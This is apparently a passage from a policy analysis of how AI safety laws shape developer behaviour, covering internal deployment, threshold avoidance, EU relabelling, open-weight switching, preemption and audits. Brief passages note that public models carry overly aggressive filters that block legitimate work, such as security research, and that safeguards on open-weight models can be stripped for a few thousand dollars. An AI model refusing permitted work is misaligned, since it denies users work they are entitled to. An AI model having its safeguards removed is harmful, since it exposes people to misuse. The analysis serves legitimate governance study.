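Legislators have covered internal use only loosely. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compared EU law, the California and New York laws and a federal bill. Both state laws address models that a company uses "extensively" internally, but neither defines the word. The state laws also don't specify which changes to a system a developer must disclose between its quarterly summaries, although companies can retrain internal systems continuously. Internal use may also be riskier than public use. Kwon and Casper note that developers often give their own researchers versions of a model that will comply with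 any request.

Brinton calculated in *If it's not safe for the public* that Anthropic's internal models were on average about five points ahead of its public models on a capability index between late February and late September. The calculation used a chart from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the gap to grow, because preparing a model for the public takes work that could go into building the next one.

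Regulation is probably a minor cause so far. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that staff at both companies were debating whether to stop releasing their best models, citing safety reasons. *Anthropic和OpenAI，模型越强越“不敢发布”*, a report by the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, comes closest to blaming regulators. It cites a claim by the founder of the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that developers had added overly aggressive filters to their public models to placate regulators, while the gap widened. That is one analyst's opinion, and it concerns political pressure more than any particular law.

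The most direct remedy is to impose duties on developers when they use their models internally. In a November 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a waiting period before a developer may use a new model to help build a better one. Patel would also require the developer to release the model to the public for at least 90 days before using it that way. Some employees would object that the best models are too dangerous to release, but Patel replies that such a model is even more dangerous when it is building its successor.

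A developer could get around Patel's rule by technically releasing a model but charging a price that hardly anyone would pay, so drafters would have to define what counts as a genuine release. Patel also accepts that public versions might refuse to do advanced AI research, in which case the public couldn't test the ability that matters most inside the company.

To measure the delay, a regulator needs a consistent date for first internal use. METR's chart used the date when most Anthropic employees could use a model, and other developers could report the equivalent date for their own models. If the law is causing the delay, the delay should be longer for models just above a threshold than for models of similar ability just below it. There may be too few models for a firm conclusion, but a regulator could still ask the developers why they delayed.

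### Staying under size limits

French firms that stopped growing at 49 employees and American companies that kept their public float below $75 million are strong evidence that size limits lead some firms to limit their growth. In AI, developers with revenue a little under $500 million are the most likely to do the same.

Legislators could remove most of this incentive by phasing the duties in. Suppose again that crossing the revenue threshold costs $10 million a year and that each extra dollar of revenue yields 20 cents of profit. If the cost instead rose evenly as revenue went from $500 million to $600 million, each extra dollar would add 10 cents of compliance cost, so growth would always increase profit. A state could approximate this by starting with a narrow audit and widening it as a company grows.

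The compute threshold is harder to smooth and easier to avoid, since compute used at inference doesn't count toward it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* advised against using training compute as the only threshold, partly because training compute doesn't measure how many people use a model.

Cloud companies could provide an independent check on the compute that developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes how President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies that rent out computing power to report clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second. At 40% of capacity, a cluster of that size would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days, enough to train a model that the state laws cover. A similar requirement today would give regulators that check, except on developers that own their chips.

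A revenue figure of $490 million proves nothing by itself. It would be more suspicious if the developer's customer base and computing bills kept growing while its reported revenue stayed flat.

### Passing the provider's role to someone else

Most duties under the EU AI Act fall on a system's provider, so a software company could arrange for its customer to become the provider rather than a deployer, which only uses the system. A company that adapts a model could likewise avoid provider duties by keeping its modifications under the one-third limit. Chrysler made a comparable choice when it designed a car to count as a light truck.

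There is no documented case of a company doing this to escape the AI Act, but the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, so companies have had little reason to try. Contracts may change before the duties apply. A regulator could collect standard contracts from the largest model makers each year and look for new clauses that make the customer responsible for compliance. It could also ask companies that adapt models how much compute they used, and see whether many of them stayed just under the one-third threshold.

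The game described by Laufer and colleagues suggests that minimum safety standards for both the company that trains a model and the one that adapts it work only if neither can hand its role to the other. The EU could reduce relabelling by assigning each duty to whichever company is able to carry it out, whatever the contract calls that company. For example, only the company that trained a model can fully describe its training data, while the adapter knows more about the people who will use the product.

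Some contracts that shift responsibility to customers will be reasonable. A hospital that retrains a model on its own records may well be the right party to test the result. These contracts are a concern when they transfer duties to customers that lack the staff or information to perform them.

### Later releases in Europe

A developer can launch a model in the United States while it finishes the work needed to comply with European rules. Google did this with Bard and Apple with Apple Intelligence, but those delays involved privacy and competition law. A developer loses European sales while it waits, so delays caused by the AI Act should be short unless the required evaluations take a long time or the developer expects the Commission to object.

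Comparing European and American release dates would mix up the effects of several laws. Britain is a better comparison because it has a privacy law close to the EU's but no equivalent of the AI Act. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the British government's AI Security Institute tests models before release only when developers agree. If a model above 10²⁵ FLOP reaches Britain weeks before the EU, and the same company's smaller models reach both at once, the AI Act is a likely cause of the delay. EU competition law could also explain it for the few companies that law covers.

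The EU could shorten such delays by accepting safety evaluations a developer has already done for another government, much as OpenAI asked California to accept the European code. But if governments rely on one another's evaluations, a badly designed test would weaken oversight in all of them.

### Concentration among the largest developers

A fixed compliance cost is easier for a large company to bear. A $10 million cost is 2% of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million, but only 0.1% for one that earns $10 billion. After the GDPR, websites dropped small suppliers more than large ones, although the overall effect had faded by the end of the year.

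So far, competition in AI seems to be growing. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) judged in August that two open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth. Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, about twice what OpenAI's service for software developers handled at the end of March. Safety rules could still be affecting competition, since it might have grown faster without them.

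Exempting small developers reduces concentration, but it also gives them a reason to stay small. Phasing in the duties would help with both problems, as would free testing tools and standard forms. Regulators should be more cautious about letting large developers coordinate on safety. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout argues that immunity from antitrust law would let the biggest companies form a cartel, and that they can share safety information without it.

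New York's ownership filings should help a regulator notice when a larger developer buys a smaller one. But the filings won't show the reason for the sale, and a small developer may stop training models simply because training has become too expensive. A regulator would learn more from exit interviews with such companies, including a question about what they spent on compliance.

### Customers moving to models outside the rule's reach

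The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. If a safety rule makes the models it covers more expensive or restrictive, customers can switch to an open-weight model from a developer that the regulator can't easily reach. In the American mortgage market, lending similarly moved to shadow banks when regulators tightened the rules for ordinary banks.

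American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint investigation of these companies. Airbnb told the committees that it runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Chinese models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 each to run.

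The committees attributed the trend to low cost, ease of customization and performance close to that of the best American models. They didn't list safety rules among the main causes. Open-weight models are already so much cheaper that a small rise in the price of American ones would probably sway few customers. Filters that block legitimate work could matter more, particularly for security researchers, who need help with tasks that resemble hacking.

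If customers did switch because of a rule, they could undo much of its benefit. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that someone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model with a few thousand dollars of compute. It also cites an American developer's finding that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which five months earlier had been considered too dangerous for general release. The committees' chairmen want the government to support American competitors, so they have reason to emphasize the danger.

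Rules for the companies that use models would cover customers who switch, even if regulators could not reach the original developer. This is another argument for placing duties on both the model maker and the adapter. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the committees' recommendations, including an American open-weight programme and an "AI bill of materials" that would identify the models inside a product.

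Such a list would also help regulators measure switching. Spending figures can't capture it, because Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing. A regulator could instead ask a fixed group of large companies every quarter which models they use, and check whether switching speeds up just after a rule or a new filter takes effect. Companies won't switch immediately. DoorDash estimated that replacing one of its Chinese models would take six months, and a company that relies heavily on an American model may need as long.

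### Pressure for a federal law that overrides the states

Companies that face different rules in different states often prefer a single federal law that preempts, or overrides, state laws on the same subject, especially if the federal law is lighter. The European Commission also favored a single set of rules when it argued for the GDPR, which replaced 27 national sets.

Republicans in Congress were trying again in November 2025 to preempt state enforcement of AI laws, weeks before California's SB 53 took effect (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed preempting state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Their draft would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google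 DeepMind twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). A Senate draft reported in September 2026 combined preemption with a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

Over that year, the drafts came to offer more federal regulation in exchange for overriding state laws. The state safety laws may have contributed by giving companies more to gain from a deal. But the hacking incidents of July 2026 could equally explain the stronger September draft, and the campaign also targets state laws on other subjects, such as consumer protection.

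States can weaken the case for preemption by keeping their laws alike, as New York and Illinois did when they copied California's thresholds. Congress could also set minimum duties and let states add to them. Teachout favours keeping state enforcement because states could still act against a company that had captured a federal regulator.

Companies that lobby Congress must file quarterly reports, so a state official can see within a year whether developers mention preemption or the state safety laws by name. The timing of a federal freeze on state laws also matters, because one that started in 2027 and lasted three years could suspend Illinois's audit requirement before most developers had completed an audit.

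### Side effects that legislators may want

Rules can also spread good practice to companies or places they don't cover. Once California requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, smaller ones can copy them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a similar process that doesn't require a law. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is a chief executive's account of the company's own influence, but competition for staff is a plausible reason for standards to spread.

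Bad practice can spread in the same way. Four leading developers have weakened or dropped promises to pause development, so developers may converge on a lower standard. The European code of practice can prevent some of this by giving its signatories a shared list of commitments. A regulator could track whether standards are rising or falling by comparing developers' frameworks each year, counting how many developers use the same tests and checking whether the weakest framework has improved.

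The other likely benefit is a market for outside auditors, which has already begun to form. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models. Amodei says Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, and he wants the law to require them.

Experience so far also shows how much such auditors depend on the companies. For the October assessment, Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep confidential information from helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and state that it had relied on redacted evidence, but readers couldn't check its reasoning. A law could solve part of this problem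 by giving the regulator the full evidence in confidence.

Auditors will also have very few customers. If five to ten developers each need one audit a year, an auditor that loses one client loses 10–20% of the market. That gives it a reason to be lenient, even if it is barred from owning shares in the developer, as it is under Illinois law. Letting the state choose the auditor would reduce this pressure. After a year, a regulator could judge the market by counting how many auditors have more than one client and how many reports base their conclusions on redacted evidence. It should also ask whether any audit has led a developer to delay a model or change a safeguard.
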